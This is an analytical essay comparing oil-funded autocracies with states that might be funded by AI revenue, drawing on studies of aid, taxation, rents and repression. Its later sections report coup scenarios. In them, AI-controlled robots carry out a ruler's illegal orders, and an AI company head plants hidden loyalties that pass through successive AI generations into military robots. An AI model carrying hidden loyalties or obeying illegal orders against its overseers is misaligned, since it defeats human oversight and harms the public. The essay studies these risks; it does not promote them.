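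Other oil rulers have also turned to foreign guards or soldiers. Obiang of Equatorial Guinea relied on Moroccan guards for years after he took power in 1979. In 2011 the New York Times reported that the United Arab Emirates was paying a company run by Erik Prince, founder of the American security firm Blackwater, to form a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers. The battalion's possible tasks included putting down internal revolts.

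The patron's aims also matter for military protection. The United States, which has a naval base in Bahrain, criticized the crackdown and delayed a $53 million arms sale, but it kept the base and later resumed selling arms. Saudi Arabia did not want a neighboring monarchy replaced by an elected government, especially one that Shiites might lead. Bermeo reports an earlier finding that aid from oil-rich autocracies helped dictatorships last, while aid from democracies did not.

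Foreign protection can also fail suddenly. From 2015, Russian aircraft and Iran-backed fighters kept Bashar al-Assad's government in power in Syria while it bombed its own cities and millions of Syrians fled. When rebels attacked in late November 2024, Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Most of Assad's own soldiers hardly fought, and he flew to Moscow within two weeks.

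### The American aid cuts of 2025

In late January 2025 the Trump administration ordered almost all of USAID's work to stop, and by mid-March it had canceled about 83 percent of the agency's programs. American politics, rather than events in the recipient countries, led to the cuts, so researchers could treat them almost like an experiment and compare places that had relied heavily on USAID with places that had not.

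The cuts to USAID quickly hurt people near its projects. *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown* (Nicolini and Sabatini 2026) uses satellite images of lights at night to track economic activity around 1,374 project sites in Africa. The lights dimmed within 10 kilometers of the sites but not detectably at 25 kilometers. The paper also compares hunger across 388 areas of 27 African countries. The share of people facing emergency levels of hunger rose more in areas that had received more humanitarian aid from USAID, and the effect grew over the first year.

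The effect on hunger was about 14 times as large in the less democratic half of African countries as in the more democratic half. This is consistent with autocrats being less willing to replace the lost food aid, but less democratic countries also tend to be poorer and to have more wars, which make hunger worse whatever the ruler wants. The difference may also be smaller than the ratio suggests, because even a small difference gives a large ratio when the effect in the more democratic countries is close to zero.

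Two studies of violence after the USAID cuts reached partly different conclusions. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues) compared regions within African countries. Harris Public Policy summarizes its results in *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026). *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) compared whole countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The table shows the changes in places that had relied more on USAID, relative to those that had relied less on it.

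| Kind of event | 870 regions | 44 countries |
|---|---|---|
| All conflict | +12.3% | No clear change |
| Battles | +7.3% | +12%, soon after the cuts |
| Protests and riots | +6.8% | No clear change |
| Violence against civilians | A rise that grew over time | +10 to 14% by militias, some months later |

Comparing regions may reveal local changes that national totals hide, which could explain why only the first study found more protests. That study's conclusions are still disputed. An outside expert told NPR (Daniel 2026) that its technical problems were unlikely to overturn the main result. But Mehrabi, a researcher who reanalyzed the data, told Grist (*Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed*) that it was a leap to blame the cuts for all of the increase. The study followed events for only ten months after the cuts and measured each region's reliance on USAID by its spending there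 from 2017 to 2020.

Rohner and colleagues found that the violence rose less where laws and other institutions limited the ruler's power, and Tan and colleagues found that it rose mainly in weak and corrupt states. Tan and colleagues also found no clear change in violence by state forces, so there is little sign so far that rulers responded to the loss of aid with more repression.

None of these studies measured whether rulers gave their people more say, but there is good reason to doubt that the cuts pushed them to. USAID delivered much of its help through charities, contractors and other organizations. That made the money hard for rulers to steal, but when it stopped, patients and hungry families lost more than the rulers did. The freeze also exempted military aid to Egypt, whose autocratic government the United States considers strategically important.

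### When a patron cares about the population

A ruler with a foreign patron relies on the patron and needs his people less, so how he treats them depends partly on what the patron wants from the country. In the 1950s, the United States wanted to keep South Koreans from siding with the communists. American aid paid for most of the country's imports under Syngman Rhee, an increasingly autocratic president. The American military government had begun selling formerly Japanese-owned land to tenant farmers in 1948, two years after North Korea gave land to its farmers. By about 1960 nearly every South Korean child was in primary school, but parents paid much of the cost, so the United States deserves only part of the credit.

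In April 1960 Rhee's police shot protesters who accused him of rigging an election. American officials pressed him to respond to the protesters' complaints, and he resigned a week after the shootings.

Britain similarly pressed the sultan of Oman to build schools because it feared a revolution there. In both countries, ordinary people could have damaged something the patron wanted. Zaire's patrons mainly wanted an air base and an ally against Angola, so they needed Mobutu far more than they needed his people. Foreign suppliers of AI could also become patrons, and a country's citizens would have little influence over a supplier that wanted only the ruler's money or minerals.

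## Whether income from AI would work like income from oil

No government lives mainly on income from AI yet, so the comparison with oil states rests on an argument about incentives. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025. They claim that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever holds power, by voting or by revolt. If AI did every job better and more cheaply than people, the first reason would disappear. Governments would then get their money from companies that make or use AI and gain nothing by training people for work that machines do. Some readers reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree, but they doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

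They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil, because AI keeps improving, can't run out, and might replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies supplied a share of state revenue like oil's in Norway (about 30 percent, by their figures) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

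*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses rentier states as one example among many in a broader argument. It claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people to function, and that voting and consumer choice are only part of the reason. As AI takes over more tasks, people could lose influence even if no ruler planned it and every AI system followed its instructions. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

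The table sets the main premises beside the findings about oil states that would support them.

| Premise about AI | Related finding about oil states | How well the finding holds |
|---|---|---|
| A government could fund itself while few people work | Oil brings in about nine-tenths of Kuwait's revenue, and the industry employs few people | Well established |
| A government that doesn't need people's taxes invests less in them | Oil states have worse health and literacy than other countries with the same income | Probably true on average, but Oman is a large exception |
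| People who pay no tax get less say | Oil helps autocrats stay in power, and a tax campaign in Congo made residents more active | Disputed, because people in Ghana and Uganda cared as much about oil money as about taxes |
| A ruler with no revolt to fear provides little | Oil rulers expanded services when mass movements threatened them | Nobody has properly tested what unthreatened oil rulers do |
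| Strong institutions prevent the harm | Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one | Plausible, but based on few cases |

### What writers on AI say about oil states

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on AI use, partly to prevent gradual disempowerment. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet most of their citizens "live in abject poverty." Venezuela has had mass poverty since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens get free health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. In Oman, few children die young, and nearly every infant gets the standard vaccines. Many of the poorest residents of both countries are migrant workers, not citizens.

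The rulers of Oman and Saudi Arabia have kept citizens healthy and fairly comfortable while giving them almost no say in government. Their actual record therefore supports a worry about something close to relative disempowerment, rather than the poverty that Irwin and colleagues had in mind. Equatorial Guinea would have been a better example of that poverty.

Drago and Laine are more careful. They report how quickly child deaths fell in Oman and accept that threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. But they also list Norway among the states that get most of their earnings from resources, though their own figure is 30 percent. They ask how the Democratic Republic of the Congo can be so poor with 24 trillion dollars of untapped minerals. Untapped minerals bring in no income, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war, upheaval and authoritarian rule.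 To explain why oil money leaves people poor, they quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil rulers will normally enrich a small circle. Eibl and Hertog's theory started from that assumption, and their statistics did not test it.

When *The Intelligence Curse* was announced on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show what good institutions do. The reply quoted older research. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that a state's source of revenue shapes what it can do, so countries that depend on the same export should end up with similar states unless they had built strong ones beforehand. Miguel Centeno described how nineteenth-century Peru lived on guano, bird droppings sold as fertilizer, and abolished other taxes as if the income would last forever.

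These passages make it more believable that easy revenue changes a government, and Karl's exception fits Norway. But they don't answer the reader's objection to the comparison. Karl's prediction also fits Oman and Equatorial Guinea poorly, which both began with weak states and had similar oil income per person.

### Finding oil and building AI

A government that finds a large oil field can live on it for decades. Kuwait has exported oil since 1946. An AI company, by contrast, has to keep spending to stay ahead, because rivals soon catch up. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that other developers can match the best model about six months later at a small fraction of the cost. A ruler who seized an AI company and stopped investing in it might lose most of the income within a year or two. To keep the income, he would have to go on paying for computing power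 and skilled engineers, at least until AI could do the engineers' work.

Drago and Laine argue that AI is worse than oil in one respect, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. They point to Saudi Arabia, which has tried to diversify its economy and reform its treatment of women at the same time. But this incentive has been weak elsewhere. As Equatorial Guinea's output fell, Obiang's government looked for more oil and gas instead of investing in its people. If AI removed the incentive, people in such countries would lose little.

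People might lose more if AI income never fell. Jordan's king held parliamentary elections in 1989 after his foreign income shrank, and Algeria allowed competing parties after oil prices collapsed. A ruler whose income rose every year would never be weakened in this way. But AI income could also be unstable, since a company may have to cut its prices when a rival releases a cheaper model, as suddenly as oil prices fall in a glut.

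### Who buys the AI and who collects the profits

An oil exporter can neglect its domestic economy because foreigners buy the oil. This is why Beblawi counted only rent from abroad when he defined a rentier state. American AI companies sell both abroad and at home, where consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. As long as those consumers live on wages, a US government funded by AI companies would still depend on them indirectly.

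That dependence might fade. Drago and Laine think companies, governments and very rich people could trade among themselves and leave everyone else out. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes agrees that an automated economy need not run short of customers. In *The AI curse* (2026), he suggests that exports, government purchases, credit or payments to households could keep up demand.

Most countries would have to buy their AI from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models such a country, with Britain in mind, and treats the AI owners' income as a licence fee that leaves the country. To see how this could affect public revenue, suppose a country's workers earn 50 billion dollars a year and pay 15 billion of it in tax. Firms replace them all with AI that costs its supplier 10 billion to provide. The table shows what a 20 percent tax on profits would raise if output stayed the same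 and the firms kept their savings.

| What firms pay for the AI | Tax revenue with a supplier at home | Tax revenue with a supplier abroad |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| $45 billion | $8 billion | $1 billion |

The government collects less than before in every case. If the AI supplier were domestic, the government could make up the loss by raising the tax on profits to 37.5 percent. AI might also increase output enough to fill the gap. But a country that bought expensive AI from abroad would lose nearly all of this revenue. Its government might then neglect people for lack of money, which is a different problem from Equatorial Guinea's.

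Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it, so that countries that import AI also collect revenue. They would tax only sales to final customers, so the government would still need customers with money to spend. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) assesses other proposals, including public investment funds and taxes on computing power.

Another difference is that Gulf governments own their oil, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and governments have to tax them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such companies may lobby to weaken a tax or move to countries where taxes are lower. They can also shift profits without moving any staff, by transferring ownership of their software to an affiliate in a tax haven.

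Governments of oil-producing countries once faced a similar problem, and they solved it by nationalizing the oil or forcing foreign companies to accept new contracts. A government could try the same with AI, though a company's engineers would be harder to keep than oil because they can leave.

Until a government did so, most of the profits would belong to the companies' owners. The owners, rather than the government, might then have a large income and little need for people. Drago and Laine call the AI companies "the new rentiers." *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, an account by Stanford's research center CDDRL of a talk by the political scientist Lucan Way, describes two routes to authoritarian control through economic dependence, in which either businesses capture the state or the state captures them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future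 in which the two merge because governments treat AI companies as part of national security.

### Whether AI companies earn rents

Cheap oil earns rent even in a competitive market because it is scarce. Nobody can create another field like Kuwait's, so Kuwait earns the difference between its low costs and the price that more expensive producers need. Competitors can reproduce an AI model much more easily. In one future that Goldstein and Salib sketch, AI companies have enormous revenues but very thin profit margins. Most of the gains would then go to their customers, and a government would have little rent to tax at the AI companies themselves.

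In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur also expect competition to push the price of using a model down toward the cost of running it. They cite estimates that companies will invest 4 to 8 trillion dollars in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years with a 5 percent profit margin, the industry would need revenue of 16 to 32 trillion dollars a year.

The higher figure is about a quarter of today's world GDP. Critics point to the industry's mounting losses and the gap between its investment and revenue, while optimists cite fast revenue growth and Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Narayanan and Kapur consider all of these poor guides to who will profit in the long run, because the industry is still changing.

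AI companies that lose money early on could still collect rents later, since an oil company also spends heavily before it sells its first barrel. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies can escape the squeeze on their profits by selling products that customers find hard to replace. A firm might find it almost impossible to replace an AI "digital worker" that had learned how every team in the firm operates. Business software companies whose customers find it similarly hard to switch have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. The owners of scarce chips, land and electricity might also collect rents, even if the companies that build the models don't.

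Carvalho agrees the concentration of wealth depends on how well AI companies can keep competitors out, but thinks AI could break democratic institutions either way. People who lose their jobs to AI lose bargaining power, whoever gets the profits. But the comparison with oil holds only if AI also produces rents. A ruler funded by oil needs people less and also has plenty of money for palaces, police or clinics. If competition eliminated the rents from AI, a government might need people less without having that money.

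### Norway and strong institutions

Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that a country with strong institutions could handle AI income too. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry and doubts that other countries could easily copy it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

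This is more encouraging for AI than the record of oil states as a whole. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so much of the income would be earned in an old democracy with a large private sector. Way likewise thinks that authoritarian rule is easier to impose where society is too weak to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, argues against the fear of gradual disempowerment on the grounds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

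The usual reply is that AI could weaken the institutions themselves. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 forum post, argues that parties, courts and civic groups are strong partly because ordinary people can cause trouble for anyone who ignores them, for example by going on strike. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why democracies arose and lasted, and concludes that large-scale automation of labor and rising inequality would threaten democracies most.

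Norway still needed its people to work after it found oil, and it went on taxing them heavily, so its example can't settle this question. Kuwait is closer to the case that worries these writers. Its citizens elected a parliament for most of six decades while paying no income tax, so voting can survive without taxpayers. But the emir suspended that parliament in 2024, which put almost no tax revenue at risk. This fits the claim of Kulveit and colleagues that a government would have less to lose by taking away people's rights if it no longer needed their taxes.

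Rich democracies also have schools, hospitals and pensions already in place. Closing a hospital usually causes more anger than never building one, although this didn't stop Niyazov from cutting services that people in Turkmenistan already used. AI could make such services cheaper too. If it cut the cost of medical care by nine-tenths, a selfish ruler would need only a tenth as much political benefit to keep paying for it, and even a weak motive such as pride might be enough.

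### Alaska's dividend

Alaska shows how a government can give people a direct claim on resource income. Oil companies discovered a giant field there in 1968, and the state at first spent the money freely. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral revenue. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its capital. According to *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), the fund now holds more than 80 billion dollars and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend has kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line since 1990. Kaznacheev argues that it also gives residents a reason to watch how the state manages its oil money.

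The fund's capital is better protected than the dividend. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and the legislature has decided how much of that to pay out as dividends. The 2025 dividend was about 1,000 dollars per person, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. Paying that to all of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people would take less than a fifth of a 4-billion-dollar draw. Most of the rest pays for government services, so residents still benefit. But they have no fixed claim to the money, even though they can vote out the politicians who divide it.

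Holmes's deeper objection to such payments is that people who live on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor govern have nothing to withhold, whereas workers can strike and taxpayers can resist. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state gains power over people when it provides most of their income. Some Kuwaitis experienced this power when they lost their citizenship, and with it their jobs and pensions. Alaskans are safer because the dividend is only a small part of their income, so its success is weak evidence of how people with no other income would fare.

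### Objections about politics and timing

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because they describe how each loss of influence leads to another but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse the process. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects results to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, whose labor protections might soften the shock.

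Similar oil incomes led to very different treatment of people in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which supports the point about different results. The oil record gives less support to the hope that resistance will work. The screenwriters could strike because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička also mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but concedes that such revolts often had only a brief effect.

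Another critic of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong argued that economic incentives work slowly, and that people are more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying that uses AI. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have no economic role. The history of oil partly supports the critic on timing. Most governments took control of their oil revenue in the early 1970s, but oil producers fell behind other countries in democratizing only around 1980. If income from AI took as long to affect politics, a coup could happen first.

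People also have some power over AI companies that doesn't depend on their jobs. Data centers need land, water, electricity and usually local permission. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area. Holmes considers local permission one of citizens' last forms of leverage, but warns that a determined government could override local objections or take the land. The Ogoni had similar leverage over Shell, but Nigeria's government could do without their oil and sent soldiers.

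## Soldiers, engineers and revolt when AI does the work

Oil let rulers do without taxpayers and most workers, but those rulers still needed soldiers who would obey, officials to run the state, and a population that didn't revolt. The shah of Iran fell after his army declared itself neutral, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria when most of his soldiers hardly fought. AI might do the work of soldiers and officials and help prevent revolts, in which case a ruler would need people less than any oil ruler has.

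### Replacing soldiers and officials

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, especially if they have relatives in it, but robots would fire if their designers had trained them to put the ruler's orders first.

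Davidson and his colleagues don't expect AI to be loyal to a ruler by default, because other people would press for it to obey the law. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that the army's new robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both him and the law but don't make clear which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. An oil autocrat would face less resistance, since he has no independent court or parliament to object.

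He might not have to replace the whole army either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fight, so a ruler might need only a few battalions of robots to defend himself. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and that this could fall below 1 dollar. Keeping 10,000 robots on duty around the clock would cost about 1.6 billion dollars a year at 18 dollars an hour and about 88 million at 1 dollar, which many oil rulers could afford.

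Officials may be easier to replace, since much of their work needs no robots. Autocrats have usually had to choose between capable subordinates and loyal ones, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. AI might be both. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Governments often miss such targets, but these plans show that rulers are interested in replacing officials with AI.

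### Preventing a revolt

AI could make revolts harder to organize and easier to defeat. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that facial recognition and phone tracking have already made it much harder for dissidents to organize anonymously, above all in China's Xinjiang region. Strikes would also be less effective if machines did the work. Iranian oil workers could cut the shah's revenue in 1978 because he had nobody to replace them.

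But a government that watches everyone still has to decide whom to arrest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting dissent must either miss real threats or punish harmless people, and that punishing harmless people creates new opponents. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 people planning a revolt. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the system required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, and so wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent people and might miss half of the plotters.

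Rulers also need people to make arrests, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that those who carry out repression can shirk, defect or disobey, however much the ruler's cameras record. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that activists can also use AI to organize and to expose corruption.

These limits would matter less if robots made the arrests. A ruler who didn't need people's work would also lose little by imprisoning 100,000 innocent people. Their families would be furious, but their anger would threaten him only if they could act on it.

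### Engineers and foreign suppliers

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that AI would free a ruler from depending on people. In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), they argue that he would come to depend on the few engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians," after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer who had made a deal with a rival could delay a warning by a few hours or make a recognition system fail on the right day, and the ruler might not notice.

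When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government gave them deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages. It tried to keep all of them because it couldn't know which engineers it would need.

Most autocracies would also need foreign suppliers. Gunitsky notes that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data center in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. A ruler whose police relied on such a model could suddenly lose it, much as rulers protected by foreign guards could lose them.

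A ruler has good reason to worry about this argument, but ordinary people can take little comfort from it. If he depended on 500 engineers, he could pay each $200,000 a year for a total of $100 million. The engineers would be part of a very small winning coalition, and he would reward them with private benefits like Russia's cheap mortgages. Their power over him would not give him a reason to build clinics for anyone else.

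The ruler might not always need engineers. Gunitsky says only that AI won't run itself "for the foreseeable future," and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that it soon would. If AI could build, repair and retrain itself, the ruler would no longer need engineers to keep it working. He would still have the harder problem of knowing whose orders it would follow. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could give one generation of AI a hidden loyalty and have it pass that on to the next, until it reached the army's robots. A ruler who bought those robots would have guards that secretly obeyed someone else.

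Gunitsky and Schneier's reply would therefore no longer hold once a ruler had AI that maintained itself, a reliable way to check its loyalty, and computers that no foreign government could shut off. Few countries could make their own advanced chips, so most autocrats would probably depend on foreign suppliers for longer than on engineers. A ruler might be in the most danger just before the engineers became unnecessary, because they would know they were about to lose their power over the ruler and might use it while they could.

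### If fear of revolt paid for the clinics

Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich governments improved access to health care and schooling after organized mass movements threatened to take over the state. If a ruler provided these services only because he feared such a movement, he would have no selfish reason to keep providing them once AI made a successful revolt impossible. Under the simple spending rule for selfish rulers, spending on people could not make him safer, and people whose work he didn't need would bring him little tax.

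In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give three objections to relying on the threat of revolt to protect people from this:

- A threat doesn't remove the ruler's underlying incentive to neglect people. It only outweighs it for a time.
- A ruler who has bought people off can return to repression later.
- Advanced AI would let states detect nearly all major threats, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

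The objection about detection and drones matters most. As long as people could revolt, a selfish ruler would have a reason to keep paying. The evidence on whether rulers break such bargains is mixed. Oman kept its clinics and schools long after the Marxist rebels had gone, though its rulers may still have feared a new revolt. Turkmenistan's rulers took away services that people already used, and no large revolt followed.

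Eibl and Hertog didn't study what happens when a threat ends, so their result doesn't show how much welfare would disappear. Doctors, teachers and patients might also defend an established health service, although doctors and teachers would have less power to do so if AI did their work.

AI might increase welfare at first. If millions of people lost their jobs before a ruler had reliable robots, he could face the kind of mass movement that led Gulf rulers to share their money. He might then introduce generous payments, but no longer need to make them a few years later.

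### Whether a ruler without fear would repress less

A ruler who couldn't be overthrown would also have less reason to repress people. In the formal models, a ruler pays for police and prisons to protect himself. If he were already safe, neither torturing opponents nor building clinics would make him safer. He might let people criticize him because criticism could no longer threaten his rule.

But his safety could depend on repression. If people couldn't organize because AI read their messages, he would have to keep monitoring them, and he might arrest anyone who found a way to hide. He would have fewer reasons to repress people only if he could defeat any revolt after it started. Even then, he might want to keep protesters out of sight, or take land for a data center from people who refused to leave.

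Equatorial Guinea's government cracked down on the remote island of Annobón even though the islanders could never have overthrown it, so a secure ruler will not necessarily be tolerant. Repression may have become a habit there, or may have been so easy that officials saw no need to consider anything else.

### The claim that secure power makes rulers kinder

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026), a writer on AI alignment, argues that one person in control of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably become kinder. Past rulers had to fight for power, many risked death if they lost it, and they had advisers who lied to please them. Herd's imagined ruler would have nothing to fear, an honest AI adviser and centuries to reflect, and Herd thinks people are mostly kind when they feel safe. Herd puts the risk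 of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent and stresses how uncertain this is.

Herd debated the question with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey …* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). According to cousin_it, people have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them. One example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents in the Congo brutalized people to make them collect rubber. That example fits Herd's argument too, because Leopold wanted the Congolese to work and a ruler with AI would not. So cousin_it adds that the early United States treated Native Americans terribly even though it hardly needed their labor.

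But the United States wanted their land. That supports Herd's argument if AI makes everything plentiful. Land and energy might stay scarce, though, and a ruler could want both for machines. People would then be in the way, like the villagers living above Nigeria's oil.

Other readers of Herd's argument doubted that comfort improves people. One compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets anything he asks for and never faces a challenge he didn't choose. Another called the argument wishful thinking, because a person who hurts others for a small gain is still cruel. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need such gains.

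Herd also expects the AI adviser to tell the ruler the truth, but cousin_it expects rulers to demand AI that agrees with them, as they have always demanded agreeable advisers. Niyazov's government in Turkmenistan banned doctors from diagnosing infectious diseases. He doesn't seem to have wanted an honest adviser, who could have told him that the ban would spread disease.

Among the oil and gas rulers, Niyazov also comes closest to testing Herd's claim, though the test is a poor one. He faced no mass movement, and his power did not make him kinder. But he feared rivals, and his worst cuts came after the reported attempt on his life in 2002, so Herd could fairly say that Niyazov was never secure. No ruler has been secure in Herd's sense, so history can't settle the question.

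### How cheap generosity could become

Herd's best argument is that if AI made a ruler extremely rich, he could make everyone comfortable with a tiny part of his income. Even slight goodwill might then be enough, so the argument doesn't require the ruler to improve.

A simple model shows how this could work. Like the earlier spending rule, it is only an illustration and comes from none of the published studies. Let R be the ruler's income per citizen and g the amount he spends on each citizen, so that he keeps R − g. The weight w measures how much he cares about citizens compared with himself. He chooses g to make this as large as possible:

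ln(R − g) + w × ln(g)

The logarithm, ln, means that each extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. The ruler gives until another dollar would be worth as much to him in his own pocket as in a citizen's, which happens when 1/(R − g) = w/g. Solving for g gives:

g = wR / (1 + w)

Suppose w is 0.01, so the ruler cares very little about his citizens. If he has 8,000 dollars per person, close to the resource rents of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, he spends about 79 dollars on each citizen, enough for little more than basic health care. If he has 1 million dollars per person, he spends about 9,900 dollars on each. If w is zero, citizens get nothing however rich he is.

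The model assumes that the ruler doesn't fear revolt, gets no tax back from what he spends, and cares equally about every citizen. It also assumes that power doesn't change w. The formula is biased toward generosity, because ln(g) falls without limit as g approaches zero, so a ruler with any goodwill would always give something.

Small changes to the model change the results a lot. In the second row of the table, citizens already have 500 dollars each from other sources, and the ruler takes that into account. In the third row, each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the one before, perhaps because he is in an arms race with other rulers. His goodwill is set so that he still gives 79 dollars at an income of 8,000.

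| Ruler | Spending per citizen when R is $8,000 | Spending per citizen when R is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Slight goodwill (w = 0.01) | $79 | $9,900 |
| Slight goodwill, and citizens have $500 of their own | $0 | $9,400 |
| Some goodwill, but an endless use for money | $79 | $79 |
| No goodwill (w = 0) | $0 | $0 |

The second row helps Herd's case. A ruler who gave his people nothing when he had oil might still give them thousands of dollars each if AI made him far richer, so neglect in Equatorial Guinea doesn't prove that a much richer ruler would do the same. The third row supports an objection from cousin_it, who argues that competing rulers will need all they have, and that those who spend least on ordinary people will win. Herd thinks such intense competition would be brief.

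Foreign aid offers a rough test, because rich countries have long been able to help poor ones at little cost. Hadshar told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would be financially almost trivial. By the OECD's count, its main donor countries gave about 0.5 percent of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and 0.33 percent in 2024, although they had become far richer. The model predicts that this share would stay constant, so abundance did increase the amount of aid, but by less than the model implies. Voters and diplomats also influence aid, so it is an imperfect measure of goodwill.

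In its 2025 budget, Qatar expected about 42 billion dollars from oil and gas, or roughly 135,000 dollars per citizen. Giving each of its 2.8 million foreign residents an extra 1,000 dollars a year would have taken less than 7 percent of that. Qatar shares its wealth generously with citizens but has never made such a payment to foreign residents. A ruler who feels goodwill toward "his people" can still decide who counts as his people, as Kuwait's did when it took citizenship from tens of thousands of residents.

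If w were negative, because the ruler hated a group or enjoyed its suffering, a larger income would also let him do more harm with less sacrifice. Herd acknowledges this danger and considers such people rare, though more common among the powerful.

### Beyond the range of past cases

No government has had close to $1 million of income for each person it rules. Qatar comes nearest if we count only its citizens, but its emir still needs soldiers, and members of his family took power from each other more than once in the twentieth century. We therefore can't tell from Qatar's generosity whether a ruler who feared nobody would also share the income.

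The studies of oil states compare rulers who differed in wealth and in how much they had to fear, but all of them had something to fear. If people's welfare rises with the ruler's fear within that range, we can reasonably expect it to fall as fear fades, but we can't tell whether it would fall by a tenth or disappear. The evidence on income has the same limit. Some studies suggest that resource wealth improves health and schooling, but none covers a ruler with a hundred times as much money as Oman's ruler.

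An AI-funded ruler might have far more money and far less fear of revolt. Evidence from oil states suggests that these changes would have opposite effects on how the ruler treats people, but it can't show which effect would be stronger, because no ruler has experienced both changes on this scale.

It also offers no case in which one person's choices were permanent. Niyazov's successor restored the pensions within months, and a palace coup removed Oman's stingy sultan. Forethought warns that someone who seized power with AI might hold it indefinitely and leave AI systems to pursue the same goals far into the future. A bad ruler's choices would then last much longer than Niyazov's did.
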